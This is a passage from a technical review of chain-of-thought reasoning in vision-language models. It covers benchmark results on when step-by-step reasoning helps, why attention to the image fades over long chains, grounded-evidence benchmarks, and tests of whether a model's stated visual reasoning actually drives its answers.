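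A model that has to choose its own region does much worse than one given the correct region. When Ge and colleagues asked their three models where to look in the most heavily shrunken images, the boxes covered the centre of the correct region for only 19–62% of questions. With the models' own boxes, 33–78% of the errors that a correct zoom had fixed remained whatever the researchers did with the region, even when they supplied the original pixels. At low resolution, the lack of detail that makes zooming necessary may also prevent a model from finding the object.

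## When step-by-step reasoning beats a direct answer

A chain of thought takes many more tokens than a direct answer, and it can lower accuracy as well as raise it. The general case for writing one rests on three premises:

- The problem splits into steps that are easier than the whole.
- Words can carry the visual information that later steps need.
- The model keeps consulting the image while it writes.

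How much step-by-step reasoning helps depends on the question. Suppose a model reads the angles in a geometry figure correctly 90% of the time. With the correct angles, it solves the equation 95% of the time when it writes out the steps, but only 40% of the time when it answers directly. Writing out the steps raises its accuracy from 36% (0.90 × 0.40) to about 86% (0.90 × 0.95). But if the question is what letter is on a hat, reading the letter is the whole task. A chain of thought can then help only if it improves the reading, and an error in the extra text can make the answer worse.

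In 2023, Awal and colleagues found that standard prompts such as "Let's think step-by-step" lowered accuracy on questions about photographs. Self-consistency, which samples several reasoning chains and takes the most common answer, helped recover the loss. Newer models also do worse on some kinds of questions when they reason step by step.

### Which tasks gain from a chain

The broadest comparison is the one by Jin and colleagues, who gave 14 ordinary models the same questions with an instruction either to answer directly or to reason first. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

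| Task | Questions | Change with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 from MathVerse | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | 200 from MUIRBench | +4.9 |
| Science | 200 from MMMU | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 200 from PuzzleVQA | depends on model size |
| Algorithmic puzzles | 200 from AlgoPuzzleVQA | depends on model size |
| Spatial reasoning | 200 from SpatialEval | not given |
| General perception | 600 from three benchmarks | not given |
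| Reading text | 400 from two benchmarks | not given |
| Resisting hallucination | 500 from two benchmarks | not given |
| Knowledge-based questions | 200 from A-OKVQA | −3.3 |
| Locating objects | 300 from two benchmarks | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | 200 from Super-CLEVR | −4.8 |

The 14 models were:

- Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL-72B
- InternVL3 with 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters
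- Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters
- Mistral Small 3.1
- GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.0 Flash

Each model answered each question once per instruction, at a setting that allows some randomness. A 2.9-point change on 200 questions is only about six questions, which would be weak evidence if it came from a single model. The gains in mathematics, science and multi-image tasks are more convincing because almost all the models showed them. Still, every model answered the same questions, so a different set of questions could shift the averages.

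Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL-72B on one of the mathematics problems. Four angles on a straight line measure x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and the task is to find x. Only the four fractions come from the figure, and the rest is algebra. Working step by step, the model wrote the equation 15x/12 = 180 and got the correct answer, 144. It chose 168 when it answered directly.

On multi-image questions, models tended to use the visual-description style without being specifically asked to, describing each picture and then reasoning from the descriptions.

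#### Why splitting into steps isn't enough

Counting also splits into steps, since a model can list the objects and then add them up, but it had the largest loss. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven objects and answered seven, but the picture contained nine. The model counted its list correctly, but the list was incomplete. Super-CLEVR uses computer-generated scenes, so the loss may differ on photographs.

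A chain of thought can also change which object a model locates. When InternVL3-38B was asked to draw a box around a pink shirt, it reasoned about the person wearing the shirt and drew the box from the top of the head to the bottom of the trousers.

Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered the knowledge-based question about a famous man associated with tennis both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning only matched each of the four names to a sport.

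Jin and colleagues suggest, but didn't separately test, that the extra steps are unnecessary or distracting in perception tasks. Their explanation fits these examples. Mathematics and science problems seem to need only a fairly simple reading of the image, after which the remaining steps can be done in text.

#### Model size and reasoning training

Logic and algorithmic puzzles require more reasoning about what the image shows. Larger models often improved on these tasks with step-by-step reasoning, while smaller ones improved little or got worse. This is likely because smaller models make more mistakes per step, so adding steps hurts them more.

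However, even a large model can do worse when it reasons step by step. In one puzzle, GPT-4o had to find the missing number in a hexagon divided into six triangles. It gave the correct answer, 3, when it replied directly. When it reasoned step by step, it tried sums, differences and averages, stated that the answer was 6, and finally gave 8.

The researchers also tested eight models trained to write long chains: VL-Rethinker and MM-Eureka in two sizes each, QVQ-72B-Preview, Skywork-R1V2-38B, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They compared Gemini and five of the open models with their ordinary versions. The five open models improved only slightly on average, possibly because they were trained mostly on mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved on many kinds of reasoning, including a gain of 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. Long chains can therefore help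 well beyond mathematics, but the benefit seems to depend on how the model is trained.

The comparison includes no Claude models and nothing from the GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 generations or later, so the losses on perception tasks may be smaller in newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all did better with a plain chain-of-thought prompt in DISSECT's chemistry test, which is some evidence that newer models still benefit on science questions.

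#### Which steps fail

Jin and colleagues broke mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions to find out which steps cause the trouble. Some questions required the image, such as whether two shapes are similar, while others needed only text, such as solving an equation once its terms are known. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and GPT-4.1 checked them. In a manual check of 400 questions, 93.0% of the mathematics questions and 88.5% of the logic questions were sound.

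Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions than on the textual ones. Accuracy on the visual questions also better predicted accuracy on the original problems. When the researchers sorted failed chains by hand, they attributed over 80% of the errors on logic puzzles to faulty reasoning about visual content that the model had perceived correctly. So even when a problem splits into steps, models usually do worse on the visual ones.

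### Can words carry what the image shows?

Some visual content, such as location, is easy to put into words, while the shape of a tangled line is much harder to describe. In the location test by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99.3% of questions correctly from accurate captions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current models lose this second kind of content before they start to reason. In their view, converting the image for the language model keeps what is easy to put into words, such as the kinds of object present, but discards fine geometry, which more reasoning in text can't recover.

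They express this as a limit on the error:

error ≤ L × (encoding gap + projection gap)

The encoding gap is the distance between the encoder's output and an ideal representation for the task. The projection gap is the visual information lost beyond recovery when the projector converts that output. L measures how strongly the answer depends on the representation.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the error is large. The argument depends on the claim that the projector places images with the same meaning but different geometry close together. If two images that need different answers became identical, no amount of reasoning could get both right. But if they are only close together, the information that distinguishes them may still be recoverable. For example, dividing a set of numbers by 1,000 brings them much closer together, but multiplying by 1,000 restores them exactly.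 The argument therefore needs experimental evidence that the information is lost.

#### The Turing Eye Test

For this evidence, Gao and colleagues built the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images in four groups:

- **HiddenText** (150 images) shows words made of smaller pictures. The words are visible when the image is small, and the pictures are visible when it is enlarged.
- **3DCaptcha** (150) shows characters that are rotated, curved and drawn in perspective.
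- **ColorBlind** (150) hides characters among coloured dots, like the plates used to test colour vision.
- **ChineseLigatures** (40) fuses several Chinese characters into one shape.

The tests covered 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. No model averaged more than 0.2% on its first attempt. Even when any correct answer in 32 attempts counted, no average exceeded 0.4%. Models trained to reason at length did no better. Three worked examples made little difference, except that they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32-attempt score on the fused characters from 5% to 20%.

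The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Writing more text didn't enable them to read these images, but later models may do better.

#### The loss may come before the words

The best reply to the argument comes from the same paper. Gao and colleagues retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks and measured accuracy on the first attempt:

| Part retrained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
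|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Vision encoder and projector | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Whole model | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Retraining only the vision encoder enabled the model to read most of the images, even though the projector and language model were unchanged and the model still answered in text. So neither the projector nor the use of words can have prevented it from reading them before. The original encoder had failed to pass on the characters in a form that the rest of the model could use.

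HiddenText provides similar evidence. Accuracy rose when the researchers shrank the images. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on coarse content instead of fine structure, but the words are also designed to be easier to see at a small size. Changing the input helped without changing where the reasoning took place. The three tested models that can generate images as well as text all scored zero, so the ability to generate images did not help.

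Gao and colleagues respond that the retrained encoder's gains didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style, which suggests that it had memorised particular patterns. They add that even a better encoder processes the image before the model's reasoning has identified which details are relevant. They would prefer a system where each reasoning step can query the visual representation again, and they note that no existing model fully does this.

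Both points are reasonable, but they don't make the test good evidence against reasoning in text. The tasks require models to recognise characters, which are very easy to put into words once recognised. A better test would use problems whose intermediate steps are hard to describe, such as mentally rotating an irregular shape. The paper's claim is also narrower than the test's title might suggest. It is that reasoning in text works well for many questions, with exceptions for tasks such as geometry, precise counting and working out what is hidden behind an object.

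The dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to ask for a chain of thought, because a longer chain can't supply the missing detail either way.

### Does the model keep looking at the image?

The visual tokens remain available throughout a chain, but a model may use them less as it writes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied this in three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1). To measure how accuracy changed as the chain grew, they interrupted chains at commas, full stops and line breaks and made the model answer immediately.

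The first part of the chain improved accuracy considerably, but accuracy then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and on HallusionBench, a benchmark of misleading images, it fell by more than two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

GPT-5 attributed 55% of the errors that Vision-R1 made with full chains to misperception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% to faulty logic. Most of the rest involved missing or incorrect knowledge. These shares aren't directly comparable with the ones for logic puzzles above, because Jin and colleagues counted misperception separately from faulty reasoning about correctly perceived content.

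Tian and colleagues report that 32% of the misperceptions were recoverable, meaning that the model would have answered correctly if stopped at some earlier point. This measure is generous, because a model that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will probably pass through the right one, and nobody knows in advance when to stop it. With a single fixed stopping point, the share of recoverable errors was between 4.5% and 8.8%.

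#### Falling attention

Several measurements suggest that models use the image less as their reasoning gets longer. In an example from Tian and colleagues, Vision-R1's attention to the visual tokens fell almost to zero by the end of the chain. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that attention to the image on MMMU dropped to 20–30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens.

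Some decline is inevitable, because a model has to divide its attention among more tokens as it writes. If it spread its attention evenly over 300 visual tokens and 50 question tokens, the image would get 86% at first and 46% after the model had written another 300 tokens. The image's share would fall to about 54% of its starting level, so dilution could account for some of the measured decline but probably not all of it.

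Jian and colleagues also measured whether the image still affected the output. They removed the visual tokens partway through a chain and compared the probabilities for the next token with and without them. If these are p and q, the distance between them is

H(p, q) = √(Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance between the model's token probabilities with and without the image is 0 if removing the image changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap. For example, if the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the image but 0.5 each without it, the distance is 0.32. The average distance fell sharply as the reasoning chains grew longer. OpenVLThinker, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, depended on the image even less than the original model did.

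This still doesn't prove that the model is neglecting anything. Once a chain contains the four fractions from the geometry figure, the model can do the algebra without looking at the figure again. The decline matters only if the model later needs something it didn't write down or wrote down incorrectly.

Models seem to check for such mistakes only seldom late in a chain. Jin and colleagues divided chains into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of reflection. Doubts about the reasoning became more common up to the middle and then fell, while doubts about the image, such as "Let me double-check the image", fell steadily from the start. When the researchers covered crucial parts of the pictures with a mosaic, reasoning models expressed more of both kinds of doubt but still seldom declined to answer. In one example, though, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the covered area, concluded that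 the information was missing and refused to answer.

#### Showing the image again

A more direct test is to restore the visual information and see whether accuracy improves. Tian and colleagues inserted a smaller copy of the image at four points in the chain or, in a second version, only a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both methods sharply increased attention to the image and reduced the late drop in accuracy. Repeating the image worked better, raising final accuracy by about 1.5 points.

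This is good evidence that fading use of the image causes some errors, but the modest gain suggests it doesn't cause most of them.

### Training models to check the image

Repeating the image makes every answer more expensive. Tian and colleagues therefore developed a training method, called VAPO, that adds a reward for remaining able to read the image:

1. GPT-5 sees the image but not the question, and writes ten true and ten false claims about it. One true claim is that the rear of a bus displays the number 1853.
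2. The model being trained writes a chain of thought for the question.
3. Software cuts the chain at 20 random points, adds a claim at each one and has the model judge it true or false.
4. The model earns a reward for correct judgements, with more weight on those late in the chain.

If sₖ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 × position)

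where position runs from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end. Suppose there are only two checks, at 0.2 and 0.9. Their weights are 1.35 and 3.86. A model that passes only the early check scores 0.26, and one that passes only the late check scores 0.74. The training algorithm multiplies this reward by 0.1 and adds it to the usual rewards for accuracy and format. It counts only if the final answer is correct, because a model could otherwise earn it by writing a trivially short chain.

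On ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 46.3% before training, 51.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.9% with VAPO. On six benchmarks, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 61.8%, 64.9% and 68.8% under the same three conditions. Accuracy also kept rising to the end of the chain instead of falling. The chains were about as long as Vision-R1's, so length doesn't explain the improvement.

The checks provide some of the clearest evidence of fading perception. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judgements became less accurate as its chains went on, approaching the 50% expected from guessing. After training, they stayed at about 90%. Some of that improvement must come from practice with true-or-false claims, but training on the same claims as ordinary questions raised average benchmark accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 when they were used as checks within chains.

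Tian and colleagues conclude that VAPO is especially effective on tasks that depend heavily on vision, which is true when they compare it with earlier reasoning models. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, however, VAPO gained 5.0 points on the six mathematical and logical benchmarks and only 3.5 on the four general ones. Mathematics problems may depend on rereading the diagram more than its simplicity suggests.

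#### Examples of looking again

Jian and colleagues taught models to return to the image by training them on examples. To create these, they paired a text-only reasoning model with a vision-language model. The reasoning model queried the vision-language model for the visual information it needed, then tried to solve the problem. If its answer was wrong, it queried again for more information. The researchers discarded problems solved after one exchange, since these involved no second look at the image, and used a language model to rewrite the others as continuous reasoning chains.

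After fine-tuning on these chains, their model went through reinforcement learning with a reward for sustained attention. The reward divides the model's attention to the image in the second half of the chain by its attention in the first half, and applies only to correct answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, academic subjects and general reasoning was:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
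|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.8% |
| With the attention reward | 52.6% |
| With the look-again chains | 55.2% |
| With both | 56.4% |

The look-again chains added 3.4 points, while the attention reward added about one. When Tian and colleagues rewarded attention in place of their true-or-false checks, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. A model can evidently attend more to the image without getting more useful information from it.

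The look-again chains also did much better than chains in which a language model reasoned from a caption of the same image. The average with caption-based chains was 52.2%, even with the attention reward. In the look-again examples, the model goes back for details that an initial description left out.

The finished model's score on HallusionBench also rose, from 49.5% to 53.9%. OpenVLThinker, which learned to reason without such examples, scored 42.3%. Neither group reports separate results for counting or locating objects, so it is unclear whether these methods remove the losses that chains cause on those tasks.

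## Correct answers with wrong visual evidence

Most of the comparisons so far measure only whether the final answer is right. A reasoning style might also make the visual claims in the chain more accurate, or make the answer depend more on those claims.

A model can get the answer right and fail on the other two. Suppose a photograph shows a bus stop on a wet day, and the question is whether it is raining. The model writes:

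> A woman on the left [60, 120, 190, 430] is holding up a red umbrella. People put up umbrellas when it rains. Answer: yes.

The model correctly answers that it is raining, but its visual claim is false because the woman is holding a red balloon. The model still answers yes if someone changes the first sentence to "Nobody at the bus stop has an umbrella", so its answer doesn't seem to depend on the claim. It may have used the streaks of rain in the picture or a language prior that people mostly ask about rain when it is raining.

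An answer key is enough to score the answer. Checking the claims requires comparing them with the picture. Testing what the answer depends on requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Perception errors behind correct answers

In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) looked for perception errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. They collected 150 diagrams from IQ-style puzzles, which use simple shapes and need little outside knowledge. For each puzzle they wrote a separate perception question, such as how many triangles the figure contains. Models sometimes solved a puzzle but got its perception question wrong.

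The researchers then hand-labelled each error in the responses of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as perception, reasoning or arithmetic. The model solved 41% of the puzzles. Of its 62 correct responses, 29.0% (about 18) contained a perception error and 54.8% (about 34) contained no errors. The other 10 contained only reasoning or arithmetic errors.

This is a small sample from a 2024 model, and the labels don't show how much the errors mattered. The model may have miscounted shapes that didn't affect the answer, or it may have guessed correctly.

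On their larger benchmark of shapes, letters and grids, the researchers asked models to describe each picture more formally, by recreating it as drawing code before answering. This generally didn't help and often lowered accuracy, and the code contained wrong shapes and orientations.

### MM-GCoT: does a correct answer come with a correct box?

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks visual evidence automatically. Its benchmark, MM-GCoT, has 994 test questions about photographs, each with a correct answer and a correct box. Some ask about an object's attributes, some whether a description is true, and some what an object is. It uses the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 for boxes.

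Their measure of agreement is

agreement = both correct / (both correct + only answer correct + only box correct)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets both the answer and the box right on 50, only the answer on 25, only the box on 5, and neither on 20. Agreement is 50 / 80, or 62.5%, because the formula excludes the 20 questions where both are wrong.

The researchers tested 12 models with two prompts, one asking for the answer before the box and the other for the box before the answer:

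| Model | Answer first: answer | Answer first: box | Answer first: agreement | Box first: answer | Box first: box | Box first: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 59.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.9% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 62.1% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
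| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 72.8% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 64.7% | 23.1% | 19.8% | 36.6% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.5% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 56.2% | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 42.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 27.7% |
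| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 72.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 9.6% | 75.4% | 9.7% |

When the models give the answer first, their answer accuracy ranges only from 64% to 76%, while agreement ranges from 0% to 57%. Answer accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can point to its evidence.

Agreement can't be high if few of the boxes are correct, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a model is ignoring the right region. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers and correct boxes were unrelated, it would get both right on about 47% of questions and at least one right on about 90%, for an agreement of 52%. The measured agreement is only slightly higher, at 56.8%, so a correct answer from this model is only weak evidence that its box is also correct. The connection is stronger on questions that ask what an object is, where agreement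 was 59.1% and chance would give about 44%.

#### The effect of model size

Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less prone to this problem, but agreement rises with size throughout the two LLaVA families. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, it rises with size until the largest model, where it falls. In Qwen2.5-VL, it drops from 56.8% at 7 billion parameters to 39.0% at 72 billion.

The drop in the largest Qwen model may be due more to the prompts than to its ability to find the evidence. When it gave the box before the answer, it located the right region 75.4% of the time, more than any other model, but answered only 9.6% of questions correctly. On questions that asked whether a description was true, it scored 23.3%, where guessing should give about half. It probably failed to follow the required format, which is how the researchers explain similar scores from the 3-billion-parameter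 version.

Retraining LLaVA-1.5-13B with grounded chains in place of some of its usual training examples improved its boxes much more than its answers. Box accuracy rose from 12.7% to 67.1%, agreement from 13.1% to 61.8%, and answer accuracy from 70.6% to 76.4%.

### VG-CoT: better rationales, but not always better agreement

In *VG-CoT*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared answers with the quality of the whole rationale. They built 13,826 grounded examples without human annotators. Detection and text-recognition software located objects and words, and GPT-4o used these locations and the correct answer to write a rationale. A second detector then searched for the objects the rationale mentioned.

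To evaluate models, they had GPT-4o rate each rationale from 1 to 5 for its use of visual evidence, coherence and completeness. Their "faithful score" is the share of rationales rated 4 or higher that led to a correct answer:

| Model | Rationale quality | Answer accuracy | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76.2 | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.3 | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0 | 68.5% | 70.0% |
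| After fine-tuning | 89.5 | 73.6% | 75.7% |

Even with the fine-tuned Qwen model, about a quarter of the highly rated rationales ended in a wrong answer. LLaVA's rationales improved by 11 points while its faithful score fell, so a good rating became a slightly less reliable sign of a correct answer. The name "faithful score" is also misleading, because the score compares two ratings and doesn't test whether the answer depended on the rationale.

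The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B still produced imprecise boxes. Its average precision was 48.7% when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box to count as correct, and 33.6% when it needed at least 0.75. The automatic pipeline produced the reference boxes, so some of them may also be wrong.

### Which reasoning behaviours predict correct answers

In August 2026, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, published a study of 15,282 chains from 15 open models. About 7,000 came from vision-language models working on visual puzzles, visual mathematics and MMMU. GPT-4o labelled each chain for the presence or absence of nine behaviours:

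- planning, tracking goals, testing hypotheses and correcting mistakes
- expressing uncertainty, matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning, and recognising missing information
- citing evidence and applying the right subject knowledge

It also labelled failures such as inventing visual details or neglecting the image. Chains about images had two more labels, one for whether the chain mentioned specific visual content and one for whether those statements were accurate.

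For a behaviour b, the researchers define

lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The results for vision-language models included:

| Behaviour | Lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Confidence matches the reasoning | +72.2 |
| Visual claims are accurate | +60.9 |
| Corrects a mistake | +20.1 |
| Tests hypotheses | +1.0 |
| Mentions specific visual content | −3.3 |
| Expresses uncertainty | −16.1 |

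Mentioning the image is therefore no sign of a correct answer, but describing it accurately is a strong one. Models answered correctly 87.8% of the time when their visual claims were accurate and 26.9% when they were not. (The 26.9% is the share of chains with inaccurate claims that ended correctly, whereas Kanade and Ganu's 29.0% is the share of correct responses that contained perception errors.)

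The 60.9-point gap may be overstated. The researchers' listed inputs for GPT-4o include the correct answer but not the image, so GPT-4o may have judged some visual claims by whether they led to that answer. The researchers also used text-only chains when they checked GPT-4o's labels.

#### Why a more frequent behaviour need not predict success

Models trained to reason at length correct themselves, test hypotheses and express uncertainty far more often than ordinary models. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of their chains, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models. Yet these three behaviours had the lowest lift of the nine. Confidence that matched the reasoning had the highest lift in vision-language models, but both kinds of model showed it about equally often.

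One likely reason is that a reward for the final answer reinforces everything in a successful chain, including parts that didn't contribute to the answer. A behaviour can also have negative lift because the model uses it on harder questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions without correcting itself and gets 95 right. On 100 hard questions, it corrects itself every time, which raises its score from 30 to 50. The lift of self-correction is 50 − 95, or −45 points, even though it gained the model 20 correct answers.

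To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight chains for each question and compared them with one another. In a vision-language model trained to reason, self-correction was associated with a gain of 15.3 points, matching confidence with a gain of 18.6, and expressing uncertainty with almost no change (−1.7). Question difficulty may therefore account for much of the original gap between these behaviours. The comparison still can't prove causation, because justified confidence and a correct answer may both result from a chain that was already going well.

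Models trained to reason neglected the image less often than ordinary models (36.0% of chains compared with 47.4%) but invented visual details more often (24.7% compared with 18.0%). Longer chains contain more claims about the image, so there are more chances for one to be false.

### CoRGI: checking a chain after writing it

If false claims are common, one remedy is to check them before accepting the answer. Yi and Shang (2026), in *CoRGI*, do this in several steps:

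1. A vision-language model writes a chain of thought, one claim per step.
2. A small classifier decides which steps need visual evidence and how important each one is.
3. A detector searches the image for the region that each of these steps refers to.
4. A vision-language model describes what the region shows, with the claim as context.
5. The model receives the question, the original chain and the new descriptions, and writes the final answer.

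For the bus stop, the fourth step might produce "a woman holding a red balloon". The method is meant to correct unsupported claims, but it doesn't rewrite the chain, so the false sentence about the umbrella would stay, and the model could use the correction only in its final answer.

Yi and Shang mainly compare CoRGI with direct answers. The comparison with an ordinary chain of thought is more useful, because it isolates the effect of checking. The gains over an ordinary chain, in percentage points, were:

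| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR (commonsense questions about scenes) | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| ScienceQA | +0.1 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
| MMMU | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| MathVista | +2.0 | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| HallusionBench | +4.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, and only some of them came from finding the right region. When the checker described the whole image instead of that region, Qwen's accuracy on MMMU fell from 48.7% to 48.4%, which is still higher than the 47.3% it reached with an ordinary chain of thought. On VCR, only about a third of the gain remained with the same change.

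Checking adds considerable computation, though Yi and Shang give no timings. A chain with five visual claims needs one model call to write the chain, at least five to describe the regions and one to answer, plus five detector searches. The checker can also be the model that made the mistake, in which case it may misread the region again.

CoRGI checks the chain only after it is complete, so later steps can build on an early mistake. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) avoids this by checking during the reasoning. A detector flags a step that doesn't match the image, the model rewrites it, and the reasoning continues from the corrected version.

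### Does the answer depend on the marked region?

As with the candle jars, a reader can check the claim about the umbrella by drawing its box on the photograph, which would show the balloon. Without the box, the reader might find another woman who does have an umbrella and accept the claim.

But even a perfectly placed box doesn't prove that the model used that region, so finding out what the answer depends on requires an experiment. The model still has the whole image. It can answer from the streaks of rain or from a language prior, and box an umbrella because the chain mentions one. In MM-GCoT's answer-first test, the model gave the box after the answer, so the box couldn't have influenced it.

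#### Changing the crop or the text

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran such an experiment on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which also crops the image while reasoning. (This group did not develop DyME.) In one condition, they replaced each crop with a randomly moved and resized one that had almost no overlap with the original. In another, they kept the crops but had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

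| Benchmark | DeepEyes, wrong crop | DeepEyes, wrong text | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crop | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | −1.05 | −13.09 | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 | −0.55 | −3.16 |

The wrong text had statistically significant effects, but the wrong crops did not. This fits the earlier finding that DeepEyes answers about as well without cropping.

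However, the two changes aren't equally severe. The inserted mistake pointed towards a particular wrong answer, while a random crop usually lacked the object. A model that ignores an irrelevant crop and uses the original image is behaving sensibly. The researchers also kept the text fixed when they changed the crop, so the model could still use anything it had already written about the original crop. A harder test would show a crop of a similar object in a different colour.

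Many of the original crops weren't useful. On V*, GPT-4o could answer 59.4% of the questions when it saw only DeepEyes' crops and 41.0% when it saw only Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for including crops regardless of what they show.

Their alternative adds a bonus to the usual rewards for accuracy and format:

bonus = 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. m is the average number of crop tokens in the group of attempts divided by the number in this attempt, capped at 2. If the average is 800 tokens, an attempt with s = 1 earns a bonus of 1 if its crops total 400 tokens, and 0.25 if they total 1,600. Without m, the model learned to make very large crops, sometimes of the entire image.

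After this training, the share of V* questions that GPT-4o could answer from the crops alone rose to 75.9%. Replacing the crops now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8, so the answers still depended much more on the text. Better visual evidence didn't consistently make the model's answers more accurate.

#### Removing an object from the image

Another approach is to edit the image and see whether the model's explanation mentions what mattered. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight open models this way on about 5,300 image pairs, with a single object removed from one image in each pair. The questions come from A-OKVQA and from SNLI-VE, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither.

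The effect of removing the object is

shift = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − p′ᵢ|

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the probabilities of answer i before and after the edit. If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is 0.3. A language model then checks whether either explanation mentions the object. If explanations reflect what influenced the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

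The correlation between the two was weak. For chains written before the answer, it averaged 0.20 on A-OKVQA and 0.13 on SNLI-VE. For explanations written after the answer, it averaged 0.30 and 0.26, and it was higher than for chains for every model on both datasets. An explanation written after an answer can therefore be a better guide to what influenced the answer than a chain written before it, even though the explanation came too late to have any influence.

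Some of this difference may be noise. In a control with one model, the image editor was instructed to leave the picture unchanged. When the model reasoned first, its probabilities still shifted by 0.079 on average, more than half of the 0.138 shift caused by removing an object. When it answered first, the average shift was 0.035 in the control and 0.096 after removing an object. Small accidental changes to the image or to the wording of the chain may therefore hide part of the connection between an object and the answer.

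Removing one object tests whether the model relies on that object, whereas removing the whole image shows only that the model uses the picture in some way. *Evidence-RL* (2026) makes the same distinction and trains models to depend on the evidence that supports an answer, while discounting their sensitivity to changes elsewhere. In the bus stop example, the model should change its answer when the rain is removed, but not when the balloon is.

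## Choosing the style for each question

No single style suits every question, so the choice for each one is whether to reason in writing and, if so, in which style. A model probably needs no chain to read the letter on a hat. It may need one for the question about the two candles, and that chain could start from the physics, a description of the image or the positions of the jars.

With m for the way of answering, the whole reply has the probability

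p(m, r, a | I, q) = p(m | I, q) × p(r, a | m, I, q)

The factor p(m | I, q) covers both decisions, because "no chain" can be one of the values of m.

### Rules, classifiers and models that choose for themselves
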